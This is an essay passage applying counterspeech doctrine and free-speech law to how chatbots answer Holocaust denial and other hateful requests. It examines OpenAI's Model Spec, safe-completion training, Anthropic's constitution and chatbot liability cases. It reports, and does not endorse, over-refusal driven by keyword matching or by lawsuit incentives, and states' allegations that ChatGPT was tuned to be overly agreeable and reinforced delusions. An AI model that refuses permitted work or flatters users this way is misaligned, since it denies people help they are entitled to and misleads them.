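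Lepoutre thinks a skilled speaker can still succeed later. When Representative Paul Ryan said that "inner cities" lacked a culture of work, his colleague Barbara Lee replied publicly that he was using code words for Black people. Ryan denied it, but her criticism stuck. In a later article, *Can "More Speech" Counter Ignorant Speech?*, Lepoutre adds that people should state the truth in positive terms instead of repeating a falsehood to deny it. They can also do this in advance, as a school does when it teaches pupils about the Holocaust before they meet a denier.

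Applied to chatbots, this theory surprisingly supports rebuttal. When a man tells a model that the Holocaust is an invention (A), the model is in the same position as the passengers on the subway car. It can go along with him or immediately object. A refusal without a reason is closer to the passengers' silence. The model can't object in the same way to readers of the leaflet (C), because it won't be there when they read it.

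### New text without its correction

A model that writes a leaflet for a denier creates new denial material, whereas a librarian who lends a student a denier's book passes on something that already exists. The leaflet may repeat old claims, but it is written for a particular audience, and the user can ask for one version aimed at parents and another in French. If the user writes badly, the model will also remove the spelling mistakes and rows of capital letters that might have put readers on their guard.

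The model may also lend the text some authority, though readers of a printed leaflet usually won't know that a chatbot wrote it. The danger is greater when the user posts a screenshot of the conversation as proof that even an AI agrees with him, or when the chatbot replies publicly under its own name, as Grok does on X. If a well-known company's product writes his leaflet without objection, the user may also conclude that his request was not unusual.

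A correction underneath the leaflet would not help its readers, since the user can delete it before posting the rest. They would see the false claims without knowing there had been a correction, and the model has no way to reach those readers.

The model could instead put a refutation in every paragraph, which would be harder to cut out. The result would be an article about Holocaust denial, which is worth writing but isn't the leaflet the man requested. If he then asked for a version without the refutations, the model would again have to decide whether to refuse.

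Defenders of engagement can fairly reply that refusing doesn't prevent much, because the man can write the leaflet himself, find an old one or try a chatbot with looser rules. A committed propagandist probably will, but refusal makes more difference with someone who has a passing impulse and little skill. It also does little harm to other users, because the teacher, the novelist and the satirist can get what they need without a clean, persuasive copy.

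### Harm that needs no belief

Rebuttal corrects false beliefs, so it can't help when the harm doesn't come from a false belief. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (Mei, 2026) describes the spread of fake sexual images, which some applications can now make from a single photograph. Noelle Martin, an Australian law student, was eighteen when she discovered pornographic images online that joined her face to other women's bodies. A caption labeling the pictures as fake would have told viewers the truth, but it would not have restored her privacy or dignity.

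Mei argues that American free-speech law still protects much of this material because the existing exceptions fit it badly. If that is correct, a developer can infer very little from a request's legality about whether more speech could repair the harm.

The messages to the survivor (D) leave nothing to correct either. One that reads "I know where you live" may even be true.

With the attack plan (E), accuracy makes the answer dangerous, because the user can hurt more people with more accurate help from the model.

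Even Lepoutre limits his argument for counterspeech to public discourse. He sets aside speech directed at a particular person to wound, threaten or intimidate them, so he doesn't claim that counterspeech can handle cases like these.

### The wrong people refused

Rules against hateful speech can hurt the minorities they should protect. Lepoutre cites a French mayor whom a court fined for advocating a boycott of Israel, and prominent American politicians who called the slogan "Black Lives Matter" racist. If officials misuse their power to condemn speech, he argues, they will probably misuse a power to ban it too. A mistaken ban does more damage, because a speaker whom a minister has wrongly condemned can still reply.

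Bans also push hate groups to use coded language. The NPD, a German far-right party, replaced the banned slogan "Blood and Honor" with "Glory and Honor". A law can't cover every such substitute without also covering ordinary words. Lepoutre's example is "welfare", which can carry a racist suggestion when some people say it but is also the normal name of a government program.

A model that refuses requests because they contain certain words would make the same mistakes. It would help a bigot who knew the current coded terms, but it might turn away a woman who pasted in an abusive message and asked how to answer it. It might also refuse to summarize Matsuda's article, which is full of racist threats because she wanted readers to know what people had received.

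Careful attention to meaning would prevent many of these mistakes, but not all. Waldron wants the law to cover attacks on people's standing but not attacks on their beliefs. He would therefore permit the Danish cartoons of 2005, one of which showed Muhammad with a bomb. Lepoutre points out that Muslims take Muhammad as a model for their lives, so they can reasonably see the cartoons as an attack on themselves. A chatbot asked to caption such a cartoon would have to decide which kind of attack it was, and no judge would hear the user's side.

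These are good reasons for a developer to keep its refusals narrow, but they don't show that it should never refuse. Lepoutre mainly objects that bans use force to stop citizens from raising what matters to them, and a chatbot's refusal uses no force. He calls his defense of counterspeech "pessimistic" because he thinks counterspeech will often fail and argues only that bans are worse. He has not shown that counterspeech is better than declining to write something.

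### The requests that remain

The harms that Matsuda and Waldron describe require somebody to see or hear the hateful speech. When the denier (A) types his claim into a private chat, no survivor will read it, so refusing to discuss the subject would protect nobody. He may repeat the claim in public later, but that is a reason for the model to argue with him now.

Matsuda's argument favors answering the user who asks what deniers argue (B). That user may be a survivor's granddaughter who has to face a classmate the next morning. She would be one of the people who bear the burden Matsuda describes, and a model would lighten it a little by giving her the deniers' claims along with the evidence against them, whereas a refusal would leave her to do the research alone.

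Both cases change when the chatbot replies in public, because the people the claim attacks may read the reply and some readers will see only one post. The chatbot can still answer, but it should put the correction in the same post as the claim.

The case for refusal applies fully to the messages (D) and the attack plan (E). For the denial leaflet (C), it applies only to writing the text, and the model can still tell the man why the leaflet's claims are false. The same reasoning covers other ready-to-publish material that clearly denies a group's equal standing, such as the "Rapefugees Not Welcome" posters from Pegida, a German anti-Islam movement.

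It doesn't cover a leaflet that argues for lower immigration, which is an ordinary political position. But a user can start with that leaflet and ask for small changes, first a harsher headline and then a line about what refugees do to women, until the leaflet closely resembles Pegida's poster.

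## How AI developers sort requests

A developer that wants its model to write a leaflet for lower immigration, but not Pegida's poster, has to tell the model how to distinguish them. The large developers do this by matching the response to the kind of request. OpenAI's Model Spec illustrates this well because many of its rules come with sample prompts and examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies.

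OpenAI (2025) issued the rules and examples described here on October 27, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the Spec that December, chiefly for users under 18, and again on August 18, 2026, to clarify how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". The notes don't detail that clarification, so the guidance on answering a denier may have changed. OpenAI also admits that its released models don't fully follow the Spec, so the Spec is better evidence of how the company wants ChatGPT to behave than of how it actually behaves.

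### Fixed rules and adjustable defaults

OpenAI ranks each rule by who can override it. Nobody can override a *root* rule in a conversation. A business that builds a product on OpenAI's models can change many of the other rules, and users can change some of them by giving an explicit instruction. Even an implicit request can override the weakest rules, called guidelines. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

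OpenAI says it keeps root rules few because it expects AI to become a foundation for other things, like basic internet infrastructure. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a further reason. If models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI is expressing some distrust of itself, similar to Justice Kennedy's distrust of officials with that kind of power over offensive speech.

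On contested questions, OpenAI wants its models by default to describe the significant views fairly and give the strongest arguments for each, with attention in proportion to each view's acceptance and the evidence for it. It reasons that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy. It also tells models not to avoid a topic merely because it is sensitive, since refusing to discuss a controversy favors the prevailing account. In one sample, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square, and OpenAI rejects a reply that describes the square's cultural heritage but omits the massacre. Lukianoff also worried about what silence leaves unchallenged, though his concern was bad ideas rather than the status quo.

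On questions of fact, the model should instead give the answer with the best evidence behind it and should not adjust the facts to suit the user's opinion. OpenAI also makes an exception to neutrality for moral questions about basic human rights. For example, a model asked whether genocide is justified should say clearly that it is wrong.

The ban on hateful content is a root rule. It covers slurs, insults and language that demeans or dehumanizes people for traits such as race or religion, but models may reproduce such material for analysis or education. In another of OpenAI's samples, a user asks for an example of propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, with an explanation of the harm. An acceptable reply quotes one line from a 1930s antisemitic leaflet, labels it as propaganda and explains how it dehumanizes people. A reply that quotes the same line and adds only that it was a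 common slogan at the time breaks the rule. OpenAI is stricter here than the Strasbourg court was in *Jersild*, where the journalist did not have to tell viewers that racial hatred is wrong.

OpenAI usually allows persuasive writing. Its models should write an argument for limiting buildings to three stories, or one that Stalin was a good leader. The sample reply to the Stalin request begins with the millions of deaths his regime caused. Political persuasion has a root-level limit. A model may write a candidate's speech for the general public, but not posts that play on the economic anxieties of Britons aged 18 to 25 to turn them against their government. OpenAI says it set this limit because its models are getting better at persuading people.

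Dangerous instructions fall under root rules too. The model must not give detailed, usable steps for hurting people, and it must also consider the user's stated intent. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb, the model gives the formula for a sphere with a note about safety. But if he says he wants the figure so that he can buy enough explosive, the model refuses, even though the formula is in school geometry books, because OpenAI holds that helping him would implicitly endorse his plan.

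### The five requests under OpenAI's rules

OpenAI does not discuss these five requests, so the table applies its general rules and the closest samples to them.

| Request | Likely response | Who can override the rule | What the text leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** The Holocaust is an invention | Say that it happened, give evidence if the user engages, and don't press him if he doesn't | The user or a business customer, within the limits of the ban on hateful content | How much evidence to offer a user who hasn't asked for any |
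| **B.** What do deniers argue? | Explain the claims factually and critically | Nobody can remove the critical framing where the claims are hateful | Whether every claim needs its own refutation |
| **C.** A denial leaflet to post | Probably decline to write it, and offer history or an account of how such propaganda works | Nobody, if denial counts as hateful | Whether denial without slurs or insults counts as hateful |
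| **D.** Messages to intimidate a survivor | Refuse | Nobody, if the messages are threats or attack her religion or ethnicity | What to do about cruel messages that do neither |
| **E.** Help planning an attack | Refuse, and perhaps urge the user to talk to someone | Nobody | Nothing important |

The gap in D exists because OpenAI treats general abuse less strictly than hatred of protected groups. An explicit instruction can override its rule against abuse, so a balding professor can ask the model to mock his hairline. The same exception could allow a cruel message to the survivor, who has not agreed to it. OpenAI's ban on helping with illegal conduct would cover threats and criminal harassment, but a single cruel message might be neither.

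The leaflet (C) is harder to classify because two of OpenAI's samples support different answers. The Stalin argument suggests that a model can write a one-sided case for an appalling position if it mentions the dead. In the other sample, a user asks for a pamphlet to recruit young people to the Islamic State (ISIS). OpenAI wants the model to refuse, and it rejects a reply that condemns the group and then supplies the pamphlet, because a disclaimer doesn't make the text acceptable. But the rule behind that sample covers extremist agendas that promote violence, and a denial leaflet doesn't have to promote violence.

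Whether the model should write the leaflet therefore depends on the ban on hateful content, which does not mention Holocaust denial. The better reading is that the ban applies, since denial accuses Jews as a group of a monstrous fraud. Its application would be less clear if the leaflet were styled as a scholarly article, with footnotes about chemistry. If a model classified that leaflet as eccentric history, OpenAI's rule on presenting views from anywhere on the spectrum would permit the model to write it.

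OpenAI tells models to carry out limited changes to text that the user supplies, such as translating it or correcting its grammar, even if they would not be allowed to write that text themselves. This exception covers "sensitive" content, and the layout of the Spec suggests that hateful text belongs in that category. OpenAI argues that the added risk is minimal because the user already has the material and ordinary software could translate or spell-check it. This argument is good when a moderator needs a racist post translated, but much weaker when a Holocaust denier wants his own draft put into French, because the translation makes it available to people who could not have read the original.

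National law can add to these rules. When a country requires a model to leave out information, OpenAI says the model must tell the user what kind of information it removed and why. If a model left something out because of the German denial law, for example, it would have to tell the user that the law was the reason.

### From refusal to safe completion

Before GPT-5, OpenAI's safety training taught models mainly to classify the prompt, then comply fully if the request seemed harmless or refuse if it seemed harmful. This works when the user's purpose is obvious, but it works badly in fields such as biology and computer security, where a student and a criminal may type the same words. The model then either answers in full, which may give the criminal every dangerous detail, or refuses and turns the student away.

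With safe completion, Yuan and colleagues moved the judgment from the prompt to the answer. The model first learns from example answers that stay within OpenAI's safety policy. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce the kind that score well. The score is the product of two ratings:

reward = helpfulness × safety

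Suppose the helpfulness and safety ratings each run from 0 to 1 and are multiplied to give a final score. Detailed instructions for a crime might rate 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a score of 0. A bare refusal might rate 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a score of 0.1. A safe overview that answers part of the question could rate 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a score of 0.6. Multiplying the ratings keeps usefulness from making up for danger and also discourages the model from refusing everything. An answer can count as helpful without doing what the user asked, for instance by explaining the refusal and suggesting a safe alternative.

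Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained on refusals. They also ran a controlled comparison between models that differed in their safety training, which matters because GPT-5 was better than o3 in many other ways. They sorted the test prompts into harmless, malicious and *dual-use* ones, which could serve either purpose. Safe-completion training made models safer, especially on the dual-use prompts, and more helpful. Their unsafe answers also tended to be less severe.

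OpenAI made safe completion its standard style of refusal in the Spec on September 12, 2025, according to the release notes. The model still judges users' intentions, as the example of the man buying explosives shows, but when a user's intent is unclear, it is not allowed to ask about his motives to decide whether to help. It gives him the benefit of the doubt, but only with an answer that would be safe to give someone who meant harm.

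OpenAI has published its own tests of how well its later models follow the Spec. Earlier models that reason before answering complied distinctly more often than those that don't. The later GPT-5 models score in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. The tests cover all the text-only parts of the Spec, including tone and formatting, so a high score doesn't show that a model handles hateful prompts well.

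Safe completion has no separate reward for rebuttal, so an accurate reply to the denier (A) can score well whether or not it gives him a reason to reconsider. The method does allow counterspeech alongside a refusal. In the ISIS sample, the model declines to write the pamphlet, then offers to explain how such pamphlets work, what signs suggest that someone is being recruited, and how teachers and families can answer the propaganda. A worried parent could use this information, though the man who asked for the pamphlet probably won't.

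### Neutrality against rebuttal

Developers often promise balance or neutrality, and either promise can conflict with rebuttal. A neutral model gives no verdict, and a balanced one presents the main positions with the best arguments for each. Balance probably serves most users best when they ask whether to raise taxes on the rich. But if a user asks whether the Nazis murdered the Jews of Europe, a balanced answer would treat denial as one side of a debate. A strict rule to present all sides would also forbid the model to rebut deniers, which the counterspeech doctrine relies on somebody to do.

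OpenAI avoids the worst of this problem. It tells models to give views attention according to the evidence for them, and to answer plainly, without "false neutrality", where no valid opposing view exists. It also tells them not to try to persuade the user. These last two instructions are compatible only if the model states the truth and then lets users decide what to do with it.

In OpenAI's sample conversations, when a user assumes the Earth is flat, the model mentions the scientific consensus and asks why he brought it up. If he replies that the horizon looks flat to him, the model explains why it would, and describes how a departing ship's hull disappears before its masts. That is a good rebuttal, and it answers the observation that misled him. If he simply insists that the Earth is flat, the model repeats that scientists disagree and says it isn't there to persuade him.

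Under this approach, a model gives more evidence to a user who is curious about it than to one who is sure of a falsehood. This approach has some merit. A person who doesn't want an argument may well leave if the model keeps arguing, and a company that trained its model to argue with every user until they agreed would have a worrying amount of influence. Developers also face pressure from the US government over the viewpoints their models express. But Strossen asks opponents of censorship to oppose hatred, and a model that corrects a denier once and then drops the subject does only a little to oppose it.

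OpenAI has become somewhat more willing to let models persuade. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviors in the first version, from May 2024. By October 2025, users could ask the model to try to change their minds. When a user writes that taxes are bad and invites the model to persuade him otherwise, OpenAI wants it to make the case for taxes and treats a polite refusal as a mistake.

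OpenAI is more cautious when a request for persuasion includes personal details. In one example, a user says he is 41, has two young daughters, is leaning toward a candidate and wants the model to change his mind. The model may give him general arguments for the other candidate and information on the subjects he cares about, but it may not build a political case around his circumstances. OpenAI points out that anyone could otherwise get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. This is a sensible precaution, and the model can still respond to the evidence that convinced a user.

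OpenAI lets its models discourage users more actively when violence is involved. If a user seems vulnerable to recruitment by extremists, the model should try to discourage him and, where relevant, describe the ideology as harmful and widely discredited, without lecturing. The model should therefore push back more against a Holocaust denier who says he is thinking of joining an armed neo-Nazi group than against one who only repeats the claim about the gas chambers.

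The ranking of rules also makes rebuttal less secure than refusal, because the ban on hateful content is fixed, while objectivity and truthfulness are defaults that a business using the model can change. In OpenAI's example, a business instructs the model to argue against affirmative action. The model does so as if the view were its own, and the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception, and OpenAI can act against a business that breaks them. It also promises never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. Outside ChatGPT, a business can switch off the model's correction of an ordinary falsehood, such as one about vaccines, more easily than its refusal to write a slur.

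### Anthropic's approach

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. In its constitution for the Claude models, published in January 2026, it asks Claude to offer balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive political ones. It limits this reticence mainly to questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even to people who won't welcome it. This supports a direct rebuttal of the denier (A), and Anthropic also warns against false balance.

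Honesty alone would not stop Claude from writing the leaflet (C). Anthropic does not count persuasive writing as lying when a user has asked for it, because both Claude and the user understand that it does not express Claude's own view. The decision depends on harm. Since many people send similar messages, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly have sent a given message and choose the best reply to all of them. Most people who ask what deniers argue (B) are students, teachers or simply curious, so an explanation with the evidence serves nearly all of them. People who ask for a clean denial leaflet to post online are much more likely to have bad intentions. Some information is so dangerous that Claude should withhold it even if only one sender in a million would misuse it, and Anthropic forbids Claude to help make a weapon capable of mass casualties, whatever the user's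 reason.

This method can handle the scholarly-looking leaflet better than a list of banned expressions, because Claude can consider what the text is for. It is also harder for outsiders to check. When a model that weighs harms refuses a request, the user can't point to a specific rule he did or didn't break. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt make the same complaint about vague rules.

### Commitments to free speech

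Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all expressly commit to protecting free expression and a diversity of viewpoints. The think tank's complaint about vague written rules rests on terms and usage policies it collected in May and June 2025, which seldom explained why limits on hate speech and disinformation were necessary or proportionate. The companies scored as follows:

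| Company | Free-speech commitment (out of 6) | Terms and policies (out of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 5 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 4 |
| Google | 5 | 4 |
| Meta | 5 | 3 |

OpenAI's low score for its terms shows why a company's terms should be considered separately from its instructions to models. The terms set out what customers may do with the product, and the company can close the accounts of those who break them. The Model Spec covers what the model should write. For example, OpenAI's usage policies ban political campaigning, but the Model Spec allows a model to write a persuasive speech for a candidate. A user could therefore break the policies by using a speech the model was allowed to write.

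xAI's Grok 4 also came first in the overall ranking, with 65% of the available points, although Grok had praised Hitler on X in July 2025. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues were measuring openness to lawful but controversial requests, and a model can be very open without rebutting anything.

None of the five companies appears to cite the counterspeech doctrine as a reason for its rules. OpenAI comes closest in its defense of intellectual freedom, writing in February 2025 that no idea is "inherently off limits for discussion" as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. Like the doctrine, this position favors discussion and makes an exception for serious harm. But Brandeis wanted discussion to expose falsehoods, whereas OpenAI wants it to inform users without promoting any agenda, and tells its model to let them draw their own conclusions.

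## Whether a limit on government can guide a company

The First Amendment gives OpenAI's users no claim against OpenAI because it binds only governments, including local ones. Lawyers call this the *state action* requirement. A property owner could sue the township of Willingboro for banning for-sale signs, but a man whose chatbot won't write his denial leaflet has no such claim against the private company that runs it. Anyone who wants the counterspeech doctrine to guide that company needs a further argument, and American law may protect the company's freedom to reject it.

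### Private editors

In 2021 Texas barred large social media platforms from removing, demoting or labeling posts because of the viewpoint they expressed. Florida also limited what platforms could do with users' posts. Trade associations whose members include Facebook and YouTube challenged both laws, and the cases reached the Supreme Court as *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that Texas would probably lose on how its law applied to the platforms' main feeds. She reasoned that a company makes editorial choices when it selects and ranks other people's posts, and that a state may not override those choices to "improve or better balance the speech market".

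Kagan relied partly on *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). Florida had tried to guarantee counterspeech by requiring any newspaper that criticized a political candidate to print his reply. The Court struck down the law because editors decide what goes into a newspaper. A state therefore can't use the American preference for more speech to justify making a newspaper print a reply.

A law requiring chatbots to write persuasive leaflets for every viewpoint would go further than Texas did. Texas tried to make platforms carry users' posts, whereas this law would make a company's own software write the text. A law forbidding models to contradict deniers would be open to the same objection, because it would also control what the software writes. If *Moody* covers chatbots, it protects developers whether their models refuse or argue back.

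Whether it covers them is uncertain. EPIC, a US privacy group, thinks later cases could depend on the separate opinions of Justices Amy Coney Barrett and Ketanji Brown Jackson, whose votes Kagan needed. Barrett agreed that the First Amendment protects people who decide to exclude a message and write an algorithm to find it. She was less sure about owners who tell an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful" and let the model determine what counts, and she asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice in that case.

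OpenAI's rules contain both specific and general instructions. People at the company decided that its models should not write a recruiting pamphlet for ISIS and published that example. They did not mention Holocaust denial, so a model that refuses to write a Holocaust-denial leaflet is interpreting a general ban on hateful content. On Barrett's reasoning, the company's legal claim is stronger for the ISIS refusal. Developers therefore have a legal reason to write the specific rules that Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt want for the sake of users.

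The Texas and Florida laws also required platforms to give users reasons when they removed posts. The Court left open whether that requirement was too burdensome. Courts might therefore be more likely to uphold a law that makes chatbot companies explain their refusals than one that forbids them to refuse.

### The leaflet in the street and in the chat

Suppose the denier writes his own leaflet and hands it out in a shopping street. He is the speaker, the passers-by are his audience, and a historian who picks up a copy can publish a reply. The three are independent, so the historian doesn't need the denier's permission, and a passer-by who distrusts her can consult somebody else. Nobody has to help with the leaflet, and a copywriter who refuses to work on it hasn't suppressed the denier's speech.

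Now suppose he asks a chatbot for the leaflet. A model that writes it does the copywriter's job. If it adds a rebuttal, it does the historian's job too, but only he reads the rebuttal. He has no second adviser in the conversation to check either text, and the people in the shopping street later receive the leaflet without the reply. There is an argument and a counterargument, but they don't come from the independent people who make counterspeech work.

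When a model declines to write a man's Holocaust-denial leaflet and explains how historians know about the gas chambers, it does only what a historian would do, and the man keeps every freedom that free-speech doctrine protects.

Combining these roles also makes the model's errors harder to catch when it argues with the man who merely calls the Holocaust an invention (A). A colleague or an enemy can point out a wrong date in a historian's published work, but probably nobody else will notice one that a model gives in a private chat. The developer can reduce this danger by training the model to name documents and archives that the user can check elsewhere.

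### Whose speech it is

When a legislature or a court restricts chatbots, the state is acting, and judges have to decide whether the output is speech. Sunstein thinks a chatbot has no more constitutional rights than a toaster. But he concludes that a law forbidding AI to criticize the president would be unconstitutional, because it would violate the rights of people who wanted to read the criticism.

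Sunstein draws on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), a case about the US government's refusal of a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak. Mandel had no First Amendment rights because he was a foreigner seeking entry, but the Supreme Court recognized that the professors had an interest in hearing him. It still ruled against them because the government has unusual power over its borders. Sunstein concludes from the case that listeners can have rights even when the speaker has none. He adds that libel and criminal solicitation remain unprotected when a machine produces them.

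The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, also points to the human choices behind a model's answers. A developer can tell human raters to reward answers that follow the scientific consensus on climate change, or answers that deny it. The trained model's answers then reflect that decision, along with the developer's choice of training data and the user's instructions.

In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) calls the search for a human speaker a "misguided side quest". Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, he argues that courts protect words that communicate something, whoever produced them. He cites anonymous speech, corporate speech and video games whose scenes depend on the player's actions. These examples are weaker than he suggests, since people wrote the games and the corporate statements.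 The argument from listeners' rights is stronger because it applies even when the words have no human author.

Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing chatbot companies, rejects all of this in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025). He calls text generation "purely a process of statistical correlation" that communicates nobody's thoughts. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology replies that, on this view, a government could order chatbots to recognize only two genders. Her reply shows how much power officials would gain if courts held that chatbot output isn't speech, though it doesn't prove that the output is speech.

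The first court to face the question left it open. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell, killed himself. He had been talking to characters on the company's service, Character.AI, and she blamed the service's design and what the characters said. The company asked the court to dismiss every claim, citing what AEI calls a "mountain" of precedent against holding media companies liable for harmful speech.

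In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025 that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. She compared the company to a beer seller who had challenged a law on behalf of young male customers. But she found that the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech, and she cited Barrett's doubts. She was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage, and she let most of the claims go ahead. The argument from listeners' rights is therefore incomplete, because a court must still find that the output is speech before it can protect users' right to receive it.

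AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the ruling's possible answer to that question "unfortunate". Conway declined to send the question to an appeals court at that point. The case then settled, so no higher court reviewed her decision. According to midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*, similar suits in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas settled with it.

Conway also allowed product-liability claims over design faults such as missing age checks, but not over ideas that the characters expressed. Lyons (2026) objects in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that Sewell's alleged injury came entirely from words, so a court that blamed the design would still be punishing content. That is persuasive about the characters' remarks on suicide but less so about age checks, because a judge can decide whether a company should have had them without assessing what the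 characters said.

### Why lawsuits encourage refusal

In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, Tone (2026), who works for FIRE, mentions a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Tone points out that a damages award is also state action. The Supreme Court held in *Sullivan* that a state cannot escape the First Amendment by letting a private plaintiff punish speech through its courts. The amendment limits a court's power to make OpenAI pay damages for an answer, though it doesn't limit OpenAI's own refusals.

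Courts have long protected publishers of general information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, two mushroom hunters relied on an encyclopedia that identified a poisonous species as safe, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable. Tone wants the same protection for general information from chatbots and fears developers will otherwise make them refuse to discuss whole subjects.

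Suppose a model answers a million questions about medicines and twenty people come to harm. Those twenty can sue, but the people the answers helped owe the company nothing extra, and people who got a refusal usually have no claim. The company therefore pays for much of the harm from bad answers and little of the harm from unnecessary refusals, which gives it an incentive to refuse. Unlike a newspaper, which can check each article before printing it, a developer can't check each reply, so a broad ban on the subject is the easy solution. Tone predicts this effect but doesn't show that the suits have already raised refusal rates.

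On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana also filed separate suits against OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and keep using it. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to hurt themselves or others. They want damages, penalties and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

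The eight states' suits against OpenAI rest on state consumer-protection laws, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that they followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. Florida had sued OpenAI in June. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects Florida's suit to become a model for other plaintiffs and to show legislators what they might ban.

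Liability for some of these complaints could encourage rebuttal rather than refusal. If a chatbot harms people by agreeing with their delusions, its developer can train it to disagree. Refusal is still easier to defend in court, because a jury might find a mistake in the rebuttal.

Some harmful requests also expose AI companies to more risk of lawsuits than others. Holocaust denial in a private chat rarely gives any one person a legal claim, but a false statement about a living person can. American law already treats defamation as an exception to free-speech protection, so a defamation suit can go forward even if chatbot output is speech. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a court ordered Google to defend a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements that its AI had made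 about him.

A case much like the request for help with an attack (E) is in court. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She replies that the First Amendment does not protect the company from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Tone himself distinguishes a stranger who explains in general terms how crimes happen from one who coaches a bank robber through a particular robbery. If the widow proves that ChatGPT coached the gunman through this particular attack, a judgment for her would not weaken the case for counterspeech.

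### When officials apply the pressure

A refusal raises no First Amendment problem when a company chooses it, but may raise one when an official forces it. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private firms into suppressing speech the officials dislike, though they may still criticize and persuade. That distinction matters for Senator Blackburn's demand that Google shut down its model Gemma. One senator can't close a company, but a company may reasonably worry about what a committee will do next. Starbuck's suit is a fairer way to deal with false stories, because a judge has to apply a known rule and hear Google's side.

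In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. The order covers purchases and does not regulate models sold to the public. A government may generally choose the tools its staff use, but it has less freedom to use a contract to control what the contractor says elsewhere. In 2013, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS had to adopt a policy against prostitution.

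That limit could become important if a developer finds it too expensive to keep one model for the government and another for everyone else. The terms of a federal purchase would then shape what ordinary users read. The order's demand for historical accuracy is consistent with plainly rebutting Holocaust denial. But officials would also decide whether a correction about racism is accurate or ideological, which is the power Justice Kennedy didn't want them to have. A law that imposed the order's preferences on all chatbots would be hard to defend under the First Amendment. Before the order was issued, Sunstein used a ban on bots that refer to critical race theory as an example of a law aimed at a viewpoint.

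European officials make demands too, some of them under the DSA. Mchangama's *How to fight back against government censorship of chatbots* cites a warning from the Dutch data protection authority in October 2025. The regulator called several chatbots "unreliable and clearly biased" because their voting advice tilted toward parties on the far left and far right. The First Amendment doesn't restrain Dutch or EU officials, who are bound by the European Convention and the EU's own charter of rights. But the reason behind the counterspeech doctrine still applies to them, since they also have power over speech that might criticize them. A published warning is among the mildest uses of that power, because voters can check it and the companies can answer it.

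A global developer may simultaneously face American purchasing rules that discourage it from taking progressive positions, European regulators who want less hateful output, and plaintiffs who want fewer dangerous answers. A model that avoids disputed subjects would draw the fewest objections, but it would be of little use to someone trying to understand a dispute.

### Reasons a company could adopt

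A developer can accept the reasons behind the doctrine without being bound by it. The listener's interest carries over best. Someone who asks what deniers argue (B) loses the same information whether a censor or a company withholds it, though a censor can also block other sources. Distrust of authority carries over only in part, because a company can act out of bias or fear but can't jail anybody, and its users can leave. A company therefore doesn't need the compelling justification that a state would need under strict scrutiny, but it does need a good reason that it is willing to publish.

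The listener's interest does nothing for the leaflet (C), because the people in the shopping street haven't asked to hear it.

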